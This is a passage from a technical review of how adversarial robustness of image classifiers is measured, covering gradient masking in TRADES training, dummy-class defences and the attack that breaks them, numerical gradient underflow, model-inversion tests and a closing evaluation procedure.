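Similar networks show much smaller gains under AutoAttack. In Ghamizi's thesis, the best auxiliary task added 5.5 points with all the CIFAR-10 training data and less than one point with a tenth of it. The comparison is loose because the networks differ. With a tenth of the data, the thesis baseline was 14.3% even under AutoAttack, higher than the 11% in the abstract. Still, the difference between a 31-point gain in one test and a gain of less than one point in the other is a good reason to rely on the AutoAttack figures.

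### A single FGSM step in 2026

Weak tests remain in use despite these stronger attacks. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (Yang, Zhuo and colleagues, May 2026) proposed two new versions of MGDA that minimise each task's loss under its own worst-case data distribution. The paper measured resistance to adversarial examples with one FGSM step, using the sum of the tasks' gradients, on Multi-MNIST, where each image contains two or three handwritten digits and recognising each digit is a separate task.

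The table gives accuracy on two-digit images for the two new methods and two of the six earlier ones.

| Training method | No attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-clip MGDA (new) | 95.7% | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.1% |
| Double-loop MGDA (new) | 92.8% | 72.8% | 57.7% | 51.6% |
| MoCo | 94.5% | 77.7% | 61.7% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary MGDA | 89.4% | 62.6% | 52.2% | 48.3% |

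Yang and colleagues concluded that their methods preserve accuracy better under attack. Double-clip MGDA had the highest accuracy at every budget, but it also had the highest accuracy before the attack. At the largest budget, it and MoCo both kept 59.7% of their original accuracy. Their other method did worse than MoCo at every budget.

The low figures in this table show that the networks are fragile, because every error under FGSM is an adversarial example. Even the best network loses about 30 points at a budget of 0.03. The ranking is much less informative, because a network can resist FGSM and still have no robustness to PGD, as Mądry and colleagues found.

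Because the gradients are added together, the step may also hardly affect one of the digits. An average accuracy near 50% could mean that the network misclassifies each digit about half the time, or that it misclassifies one nearly always and the other rarely.

There is also little reason to expect strong protection from this kind of training, because its worst-case distributions give more weight to difficult training examples but add no altered images. Any robustness to adversarial examples would therefore be a side effect, and would need stronger testing than robustness from a method that trains on such examples directly. Running PGD on each digit's loss separately, from several starting points, would take little compute for images this small and would show whether the model can still read either digit under attack.

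## The weight on the robustness term in TRADES, 2019–2026

A network trained directly on altered images can still only appear robust. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, trains a network on a weighted sum of two losses, one for accuracy on unaltered images and one for steady predictions under attack. The weight on the second loss, usually written β, was meant to control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that a small β can produce networks that look unusually robust under PGD but do very badly under AutoAttack. Sometimes, training runs that differed only in their random seed produced some networks with this problem and some without it.

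### Two kinds of error and one weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two groups. Natural errors are inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary errors are inputs that it gets right, but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can tip them over. Therefore

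robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Reducing natural error can increase robust error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues gave the example of a line divided into intervals of length ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows this pattern makes no natural errors, but every point is within ε of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

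TRADES replaces both error rates with smooth losses:

L = CE(p(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here p(x) is the vector of class probabilities for the image x, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and x′ is any image within the perturbation budget. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

It is zero when the two sets are identical. The second term does not use the correct label, so it rewards steady predictions whether or not they are right. With β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. With an enormous β, the network could do well by giving every image the same answer, like the second classifier on the line. (The original paper writes the weight as 1/λ.)

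Adversarial logit pairing has a similar penalty, but its training attack raises the classification loss. In TRADES, the attack raises the KL term, usually with ten steps of PGD. Because this term and its gradient are zero at the original image, the attack has to start from a slightly and randomly shifted copy.

### The usual values of β

Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked them using 20-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.031. The table shows results for five of those values.

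| β | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The weight β seemed to work as intended, since raising it increased robustness and reduced accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues recommended values from 1 to 10 and used 1 and 6 in their main experiments.

Most later researchers used 6 or a value close to it. *SORA* (2026) uses 6 for CIFAR-10, citing the original recommendation. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which adapts TRADES to attacks that change only a few pixels, also uses 6 and found similar results with 3. Smaller weights are still in use. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 1,440 ways to fine-tune image classifiers, sets the weight to 1.

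Even in the original paper, which weight appeared more robust depended on the attack. On a larger network, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 49.1% with β = 1 and 56.6% with β = 6. Under the C&W attack, it was 84.0% and 81.2%, so the smaller weight appeared more robust. But C&W hardly worked on either model, and the order followed their accuracy on unaltered images, which was 88.6% and 84.9%.

The network with β = 6 kept most of its measured accuracy under stronger attacks. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports an accuracy of 55.2% under a 100-step attack on the cross-entropy loss and 53.1% under AutoAttack. The original PGD figure was therefore about 3.5 points too high, a small error compared with those for Adv-Interp or the logit penalties. But the experiment that varied β used only PGD.

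### Networks that differed only in their seed

Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with β = 3 and identical settings except for the random seed. The seed determines the network's starting parameters and the order of the training images, among other things. The runs produced two kinds of network:

| Kind of network | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
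|---|---|---|
| Stable | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 28.7% | 10.4% |

The masked network appeared 4.3 points more robust than the stable one under ten steps of PGD (PGD-10), but was about half as accurate under AutoAttack.

To count such cases, Li and colleagues compared PGD-10 with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack is normally weaker, so it should leave accuracy higher. They classed a run as masked if accuracy was at least 8 points lower under Square Attack than under PGD-10. This test adds a threshold to one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. The threshold is strict, since a run with a gap of 5 points would count as unmasked even though Square Attack had clearly beaten PGD-10.

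With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, the number of masked runs on CIFAR-100 fell as β rose:

| β | Masked runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 7 of 10 |
| 6 | 0 of 10 |

The difference between the smallest and largest weights is far too large to be chance, although the difference between β = 1 and β = 3 could be. The ten unmasked runs with β = 6 do not show that this weight is safe. If 26% of all such runs were masked, ten in a row would still be unmasked about one time in 20. At a batch size of 128, one of ten runs with β = 6 was masked.

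Smaller batches, higher learning rates and more classes all made masking more likely. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule during training did not reliably prevent it. In one result with such a schedule and β = 1, accuracy was 28.8% under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

### How the training attack stops working

Li and colleagues concluded that the masked networks had overfitted to the attack used in training. Training can lower the KL term by making the network robust or by distorting its loss surface so that ten steps of PGD no longer find the adversarial examples. Tramèr and Boneh had seen the second outcome in their MNIST networks. Once the attack finds few adversarial examples, the KL term is small and training optimizes almost entirely for accuracy on clean images. A PGD-10 test then misses the adversarial examples for the same reason the training attack does.

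Real robustness lowers clean accuracy, by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 as β rises from 1 to 5. This tradeoff may explain why a small β is risky. When the clean loss makes up most of the total, training is more likely to find a solution that defeats the attack without losing accuracy. The counts of masked runs are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues used a measure called the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC). For an L∞ budget of ε, it is

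FOSC(x′) = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

where x′ is the attack's final image, g is the gradient of the attack's loss there, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The formula gives the largest further rise in the loss that the gradient promises anywhere in the budget. If the loss were a straight line, the best image would be x + ε · sign(g), and moving there from x′ would raise the loss by exactly this amount.

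For example, suppose an image has two pixels, ε is 8, and the gradient at the end of the attack is (3, −1). If the attack has changed the pixels by (+8, −8), the measure is 8 × 4 − (24 + 8) = 0, because the attack has moved both pixels as far as ε allows in the directions given by the gradient. If it has changed them by (+8, +8), the measure is 32 − (24 − 8) = 16, because the attack has stopped while the gradient still points toward lowering the second pixel.

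A high value is therefore a sign that PGD has not converged, which is expected on a distorted loss surface. The measure takes little extra computation because PGD already computes gradients of this kind. However, it would not detect masking caused by vanishing gradients, since it is zero whenever g is zero. It also grows with the scale of the loss, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

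The loss used by the training attack appears to matter too. When Li and colleagues trained on examples that raised the cross-entropy loss instead of the KL term, the masking disappeared. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also trains the network against small harmful changes to its parameters, did not help.

One possible reason is that KL is what Tramèr and colleagues called an inconsistent attack loss. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and the only other class 0.4. Changing these to 0.99 and 0.01 produces a divergence of 1.18, although the network is now more certain of the right answer. Swapping the two probabilities would fool the network but produces a divergence of only 0.08. Cross-entropy avoids this fault because it rises only when the correct class's probability falls.

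*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) raises a similar objection to attacks that leave the order of the classes intact, and adds cross-entropy to the KL term in its training attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues more broadly that the training attack is weak when attacker and defender share a convenient substitute for the error rate, and gives them separate objectives instead. Networks trained this way performed about as well as those from ordinary adversarial training with early stopping. This is evidence that the method works, but doesn't show an improvement over ordinary training.

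*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) had earlier made TRADES look more stable than standard adversarial training. When the training images were given random labels, TRADES could still fit them, while standard adversarial training could fail because of unstable gradients. That result is about whether training converges, and a network that converges smoothly can still only seem to resist attack.

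### Recovery and repair with noise

Some of the masked runs recovered without intervention later in training, and the gap between the attacks closed. Li and colleagues called this self-healing and looked for a way to trigger it deliberately.

To fix this, they monitor FOSC during training and add Gaussian noise to the input images when it passes a threshold. The noise moves each image away from the point around which the network has shaped its loss surface, which should give the training attack a chance to find adversarial examples again. They also recommend safer settings or retraining with another seed.

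Training with logit squeezing also included noise, yet PGD still overestimated the robustness of the resulting models. A repaired TRADES network therefore needs the same checks as any other, including an attack that does not use gradients.

### Choosing the checkpoint with the best PGD score

Researchers usually save checkpoints of a network throughout training, test each on held-out images, and keep the best. AutoAttack is slow, so they often use PGD to choose the checkpoint and run AutoAttack once at the end.

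With TRADES, selecting by PGD score can pick the wrong network. Of the two CIFAR-100 networks above, a researcher using PGD-10 would choose the masked one. Self-healing doesn't prevent this, because a run that recovers from masking may have had its best PGD score during the masked period, and the researcher keeps that checkpoint.

Picking the best of several seeds makes the problem worse. If one run in ten is masked, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one masked run, and its inflated score may well be the highest. A final AutoAttack test would reveal the low accuracy, but by then the researcher may have discarded the better checkpoints.

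Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy under PGD can work when the training attack is much weaker. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied adversarial training with a single FGSM step. In one run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the data, while the network still resisted the training attack. Accuracy under three-step PGD was also misleading, rising to 86% as the network collapsed. Selecting by PGD-10 would have ruled out the collapsed checkpoints. In TRADES, PGD-10 is so similar to the training attack that it can miss the failure.

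The training loss barely reflected the collapse. Pan moved step by step from a running average of the network's parameters, which had stayed robust, to the parameters after the collapse. The loss changed by at most 7.5% between them, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD-10. Pan's repair resets the parameters to their running average when accuracy under PGD-10 drops. This prevented lasting collapse in every run of a method that otherwise failed half the time on CIFAR-10. The same trigger would not work for a masked TRADES run, because its PGD-10 accuracy goes up.

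It would be safer to run Square Attack on the leading TRADES checkpoints before choosing one. With 1,000 held-out images and an accuracy near 20%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a gap of 8 points would be easy to see. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still selects robust models by their accuracy under 20-step PGD, although its TRADES networks use β = 6, where masking seems to be rare.

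### How far the finding reaches

Li and colleagues used only one type of network. The problem was much less common on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was masked with β = 1 and none were with β = 6. Six runs are too few to estimate the rate well, since one in six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 64%.

Nobody appears to have repeated the CIFAR-100 runs with small weights. The closest independent evidence is for CIFAR-10, from Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*. They trained a different architecture with several seeds for each weight, and reported these averages:

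| β | No attack | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gap between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% | 2.72 |
| 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% | 2.80 |
| 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% | 3.24 |

The gaps are smaller than the 4.29 points for standard adversarial training in the same experiment. Accuracy under AutoAttack also varied by only about 0.3 points or less between seeds, so a badly masked run is unlikely to be hidden in the averages. These results support the view that TRADES is reliable on CIFAR-10 at ordinary weights, but they do not show what happens at β = 1 or with 100 classes.

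*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites Li and colleagues and presents a testing tool with a masking detector named after FOSC. The detector computes the average gradient length, which is a different quantity from FOSC. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is equally long whether or not the attack has converged. Talluri set the detector's threshold on the same 12 masked configurations used to report its 92% detection rate, and trained no TRADES networks, so the work neither confirms nor contradicts the original finding.

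The benchmark that sets β to 1 guards against masking in two ways. It creates its training examples with cross-entropy, the change that removed masking for Li and colleagues, and it measures robustness with AutoAttack, on which any networks that were still masked would score low.

At β = 0, a network has almost no accuracy under PGD, so there is nothing to overstate. Masking must therefore increase at first as β rises from zero, and then decrease before β reaches 6. The initial increase is consistent with the history of logit penalties, where adding the penalty caused the masking. Two of those penalties used no adversarial examples in training, so there was less reason to expect the later decrease from them. Li and colleagues tested no weights between 0 and 1, and the weight at which masking is worst remains unknown.

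### Soft labels from a second network

Another proposed remedy changes the clean loss but not β. In *LTD* (low-temperature distillation), Chen and Lee (2021) replaced the usual labels in TRADES with the predictions of a second network, the teacher, which is accurate but not robust because it has only ordinary training. Its predictions can show, for instance, that a picture of a car looks a little like a truck.

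A higher temperature T makes these labels softer, because the teacher's logits are divided by T before the softmax. With logits of 8, 3 and 0, the label is (0.993, 0.007, 0.000) at T = 1, (0.64, 0.23, 0.13) at T = 5 and (0.43, 0.31, 0.25) at T = 15.

An older defence, defensive distillation, also used soft labels. It trained the network at a high temperature and ran it at 1, which multiplied its logits and made its gradients vanish. Chen and Lee avoided this by keeping the trained network's temperature fixed and changing only the teacher's.

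The table shows their results on CIFAR-10.

| Labels | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (original TRADES network) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Soft, T = 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| Soft, T = 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| Soft, T = 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| Soft, T = 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| Soft, T = 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |

The gain of 2 points at T = 5 held under a strong attack. About two-thirds of it also appeared at T = 1, where a confident teacher's labels are almost the same as ordinary ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from other differences between Chen and Lee's training and the original network's.

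At T = 15, Chen and Lee observed robust accuracy close to 100% during training, yet AutoAttack fooled the network on every image. Fu and colleagues' networks had failed in much the same way under heavy label smoothing, which very soft labels resemble.

By comparison, the weight on the KL term made little difference. When Chen and Lee combined their method with AWP and varied the weight from 3 to 7, accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 56.2% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10 and between 30.6% and 31.1% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is mildly encouraging, because Li and colleagues found masking in most runs at a weight of 3. But Chen and Lee used a different network and added AWP, and they did not test weights below 3 or report how results varied across seeds. Soft labels thus add some robustness at ordinary weights, but whether they prevent the masking that small weights cause is untested.

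### Other weights that PGD misjudges

PGD can also fail to reveal a real improvement. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds another weighted term to TRADES. As the new term's weight increased, accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed nearly constant while accuracy under AutoAttack rose. At the highest weight, accuracy under both AutoAttack and C&W dipped slightly. A researcher who tuned this weight with PGD would have had little reason to raise it.

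In *ExGrad*, testing with PGD leads to the wrong choice of setting. For every batch of images, Ye and colleagues recompute the weights used to combine the gradients of three losses: one on clean images, one on adversarial images, and one on adversarial images with the network's parameters also perturbed. The weights must add up to 1 but can be negative, and a limit R controls how far they can be from equal. In practice, the method soon gives the clean loss a negative weight, which becomes more negative as R increases.

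| R | No attack | PGD-20 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 55.57% | 51.25% |
| 1.0 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 57.64% | 50.71% |
| 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 57.48% | 49.96% |

Raising R from 0.8 to 1.2 improves accuracy under PGD by 2.7 points and lowers it under AutoAttack by 1.3. Auto-PGD's better step sizes explain little of the disagreement, since accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is also higher at the larger values of R. Most of the further drop in accuracy under AutoAttack comes from the targeted version of Auto-PGD, which alone reduces accuracy to 49.98% at R = 1.2. All three networks keep about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, so they are substantially robust, but a researcher who chose R by accuracy under PGD would pick the least robust of the three.

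## Defences that a standard set of attacks misjudged, 2025–2026

AutoAttack revealed TRADES networks whose robustness PGD had overestimated, but a fixed set of attacks can also give misleading results. AutoAttack's four attacks all search, in different ways, for an input whose highest logit belongs to an incorrect class. A defence that changes the meaning of the outputs can therefore make all four fail. One such defence had a robust accuracy of 58.6% under AutoAttack and 29.5% under an attack designed for that defence.

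### Dummy classes

Adversarial training teaches a network to give an image and its adversarial version the same label. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that this requirement is too strict. They compared four kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that, for more than 80% of test images, the PGD attack fooled either all four networks or none. They attributed this overlap to the shared training objective, although some images may be hard for any network.

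The DUCAT defence doubles the number of classes by giving each real class a dummy partner, so a network for ten classes has 20 outputs. Training steers unaltered images mainly towards their real class and adversarial images mainly towards that class's dummy. If the trained network predicts "dummy cat", the software changes the answer to "cat".

The training loss has three weights:

L = α · [β₁ · ℓ(x, y) + (1 − β₁) · ℓ(x, y + C)] + (1 − α) · [β₂ · ℓ(x′, y + C) + (1 − β₂) · ℓ(x′, y)]

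Here ℓ(x, k) is the cross-entropy loss of image x for class k, x′ is the adversarial image, and y + C is the dummy partner of the true class y. The weight α divides the loss between unaltered and adversarial images, and β₁ and β₂ control how sharply training separates the two.

Wang and colleagues first set β₁ = β₂ = 1, which makes the separation complete. The network did very well under ten steps of PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. Softer weights seemed to solve the problem. Adding dummy classes to standard adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.9% to 88.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%, averaged over three runs.

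Wang and colleagues saw an advantage in converting dummy classes to real ones outside the network, where gradients do not reach. But an attacker who knows the defence can account for this step.

### An attack on both labels

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual attack losses fail here. Suppose the network gives a cat picture probabilities of 0.5 for "cat", 0.4 for "dummy cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The table shows how strongly two attack losses push each logit up or down.

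| Logit | Cross-entropy on "cat" | Weighted loss on "cat" and "dummy cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.50 | −0.06 |
| Dummy cat | +0.40 | −0.04 |
| Dog | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Cross-entropy pushes the "dummy cat" logit up four times as strongly as the "dog" logit. Once "dummy cat" has the highest logit, the attack has reached its goal, but the software turns the answer back into "cat". A margin loss has the same fault, because the highest "wrong" logit is usually that of the dummy class.

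An attack on this defence really succeeds only if some other class beats both labels:

max(z_y, z_y+C) < max of all other logits

DAWA therefore attacks both labels with a weighted sum:

L = w · CE(z/Δ, y) + (1 − w) · CE(z/Δ, y + C)

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_y − z_y+C)))

The vector z holds the logits, and Δ is the gap between the two highest. The attack treats this gap as a constant. The weight w depends on which of the two labels is ahead. With c = 2, w is 0.88 when the true class leads its dummy by 1, 0.5 when they are level and 0.12 when the dummy leads by 1. The attack therefore concentrates on the stronger label without ignoring the other.

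Setting c to 0 would fix both weights at 0.5, and a very large c would make the attack switch abruptly between the labels. Yu and colleagues found that c ≈ 2 worked best on the network with 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and that the attack was weaker at c = 100.

With c = 1 and no division by Δ, these weights give exactly the gradient of −log(p_y + p_y+C), the cross-entropy loss of a single class that merges the two labels. The last column of the table shows this case. A tester could also merge each pair of outputs before running AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues did not report such a test, so it is unclear how much of AutoAttack's error it would have removed.

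The next table gives robust accuracy with an L∞ budget of 8/255. MART and Cons-AT are variants of adversarial training. The last column shows results with 1,000 attack steps and additional attacks aimed at particular wrong classes.

| Dataset and training | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, DAWA | Dummy classes, longer DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
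| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Cons-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Cons-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

Dummy classes appeared to help all six networks under AutoAttack. Under the longer DAWA, these networks scored 7 to 17 points below the AutoAttack result for the same training without dummy classes. They remained more accurate on unaltered images, so the defence had traded robustness for accuracy, which it was meant to avoid.

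The loss accounts for most of the difference. Yu and colleagues ran an attack with the same 100 steps, step sizes, momentum and division by Δ as DAWA, but with cross-entropy on the true class alone as the loss. It left the first network in the table with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 32.0% under DAWA. On that network, three steps of DAWA lowered accuracy further than all of AutoAttack did.

### Gradients that round to zero

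An attack can also fail on a network that has no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a US ballot. In their scenario, the attacker controls ballot printing and adds faint noise to an empty bubble so that the scanner reads it as a vote.

Telling a blank bubble from a filled one is easy, and some of the networks became extremely confident. On many images, their cross-entropy gradients rounded to zero, as had happened with one of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 models. With two classes, the gradient for an image of class 1 is

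(p₁ − 1)∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂

One image had logits of 49.218 and −48.582. The gap is 97.8, so p₂ is about e^−97.8, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. 32-bit floating-point numbers keep their full precision only down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and the computer rounded p₂ to 0 and p₁ to 1. This made both terms of the gradient exactly zero.

| Image | Logits | p₂ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.218 and −48.582 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, rounded to 0 | Zero |
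| B | 18.516 and −18.059 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Tiny but usable |
| A, logits divided by 10 | 4.922 and −4.858 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | Usable |

The two images look similar. A tiny gradient is enough to attack image B because an L∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. Dividing the logits by ten restores the gradient for image A. Using 64-bit numbers, which can be as small as about 10⁻³⁰⁸, should also help, but Mahmood and colleagues did not test this. A random starting point is less reliable because the gradient may be zero there too.

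The denominator of the DLR loss needs a third logit, which a two-class network does not have, so the revised attack used only the numerator. The numerator is the ordinary margin loss, which involves no exponentials, so its gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident.

The table shows the accuracy of two small residual networks under Auto-PGD. One was trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, and the other was also trained on ambiguous marks.

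| L∞ budget (0–255 scale) | Clear bubbles, cross-entropy | Clear bubbles, margin loss | With ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | With ambiguous marks, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

The cross-entropy results show two clear warning signs. The second network's accuracy rose with the attack budget, and neither network's accuracy fell to zero even when the attacker could change every pixel completely. The first network may still be robust to small changes, since the margin loss also failed at budgets of 4 and 8. On two of the other classifiers, a linear model and a vision transformer called CaiT, the two losses gave almost identical results at every budget.

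A robust accuracy that would be impressive in other settings can be too low for an election. Mahmood and colleagues considered a race with a two-point margin in which 12% of voters make no choice, every ballot carries an altered bubble for the trailing candidate, and the scanner misreads 10% of these bubbles. If 30% of the voters whose ballots now show two votes submit them anyway, the trailing candidate wins by about half a point. In physical tests, printing and scanning removed much of the noise, but the attack still worked on some of the classifiers.

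*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* examines numerical precision in networks with more than two classes. Its attack multiplies the logits by c = t/Δ before computing cross-entropy. The main part of the gradient is then proportional to c · (1 − p_top), where p_top is the highest probability after rescaling. This product is small if c is too small, and also if c is too large, because p_top is then almost 1. The attack therefore recomputes the best value of t at every step. With two classes, the best t is always about 1.28, so the attack would divide the logits of image A by about 76.

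Rescaling the loss made a large difference on one CIFAR-10 defence, neural level sets. Its accuracy was 81.3% without an attack, 79.1% under 100 attack steps with ordinary cross-entropy, and 40.1% with the rescaled loss, close to the 39.8% under AutoAttack. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ budget of 8/255, rescaling lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 points.

Rescaling also changes the attack's direction, so precision may not be the reason for these smaller improvements. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, cross-entropy gives the second class about 7.4 times the weight of the third. Dividing the logits by 2 reduces that ratio to about 2.7. Running the original loss with 64-bit numbers would separate the two effects.

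Evaluations still need a varied set of attacks, even with a more precise gradient. A CIFAR-10 model trained with MMA kept 47.1% accuracy against an attack using the rescaled loss but only 39.8% against AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

### A parallel case in privacy testing

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found a similar testing failure with model inversion attacks, which try to recover recognisable faces of the people whose photographs trained a face classifier. These attacks threaten privacy and do not try to make the classifier give wrong answers, so their success rate does not measure robust accuracy.

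The attacker adjusts the input of an image generator until the target classifier confidently recognises a chosen person in the generated picture. A separate classifier is then run on the pictures, and the share in which it recognises the chosen person is the measured leakage. A weak attack makes leakage look too low, just as it makes robust accuracy look too high.

Negative label smoothing is a defence that makes a network overconfident so that its gradients are less useful for reconstruction. Its inventors had tested it separately against a higher learning rate, which acts as the attack's step size, and against a cross-entropy loss, but not against both together. Smith and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and used either cross-entropy or a negatively smoothed version of it as the loss.

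On FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs, measured leakage from the defended network rose from 10.5% to as much as 69.2%, with the negatively smoothed loss producing the highest figure. Leakage from an undefended network rose from 82.3% to 96.9%, so the defence's apparent benefit shrank from 72 percentage points to 28. On CelebA, another set of celebrity photographs, leakage from the defended network rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

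A tester who starts from the default and changes one setting at a time can easily miss such a case. Three losses and two learning rates give six combinations, but this method tries only four. Smith and colleagues used the other two.

The measured success of an attack also depends on the judge. For one adversarially trained network, the standard judge recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained judge recognised 90.1% of the same pictures.

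### Searching for the smallest change

Most of the attacks so far start from a fixed perturbation budget. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, instead searches for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, so one run gives robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes it finds for five images are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 4, 40% at 8 and 20% at 10.

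In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built sets of such attacks from a pool of seven methods, with restarts and versions aimed at particular classes. An algorithm repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack most improved the combined result per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They used 17 defended models to choose the attacks and 13 others to test them, with sets limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

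The table compares the largest set with AutoAttack on those 13 models at the usual budget for each norm.

| Norm | Models on which the new set did at least as well | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower with the new set |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower with the new set |
| L∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points lower with AutoAttack |

AutoAttack thus remained slightly stronger in the setting where researchers use it most. It also needed fewer queries, at most about 6,700 per image on these models under L∞. Its worst result under L2 was on an ImageNet model, which kept 20.3% accuracy against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the new set.

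The choice of budget often changed which defence looked best. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at several L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. They propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve. This avoids choosing one budget, but a model that is strong at large budgets can rank well despite being weak at small ones.

As a shortcut, they also suggest that a tester can reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve. But a stronger attack could lower the established model's curve even further. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same reasoning would have favoured the dummy-class network (58.6% under AutoAttack) over standard adversarial training (46.7%), before DAWA reversed their order.

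The new sets contain only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the sets cannot reliably test defences with masked gradients. The sets also count any change in the highest output as a success, so dummy classes could make the results misleading too.

### A test procedure

These failures suggest the following procedure for testing a network trained on a weighted loss:

1. Define success by the system's final answer, after any mapping from dummy classes or other processing. For a model with several tasks, use the main task's own score.
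2. Count the images whose gradient is zero. If there are any, rescale the logits or use 64-bit numbers. Check that an attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on every image.
3. Run gradient attacks with several losses, including cross-entropy, a margin loss and one designed for the defence. Where a loss has several terms, vary its weights, and let them change during the search.
4. Combine each loss with both small fixed steps and large steps that shrink, and restart from several random points.
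5. Run a black-box attack that uses the final answers.
6. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, and repeat the test at several budgets.
7. Train each setting with several random seeds and report every run. Use separate images to choose loss weights and checkpoints.

The random seed matters because some TRADES settings produced masked networks in only some runs. Every network should also be tested with the same attacks, or a difference in testing effort could look like a difference in robustness.

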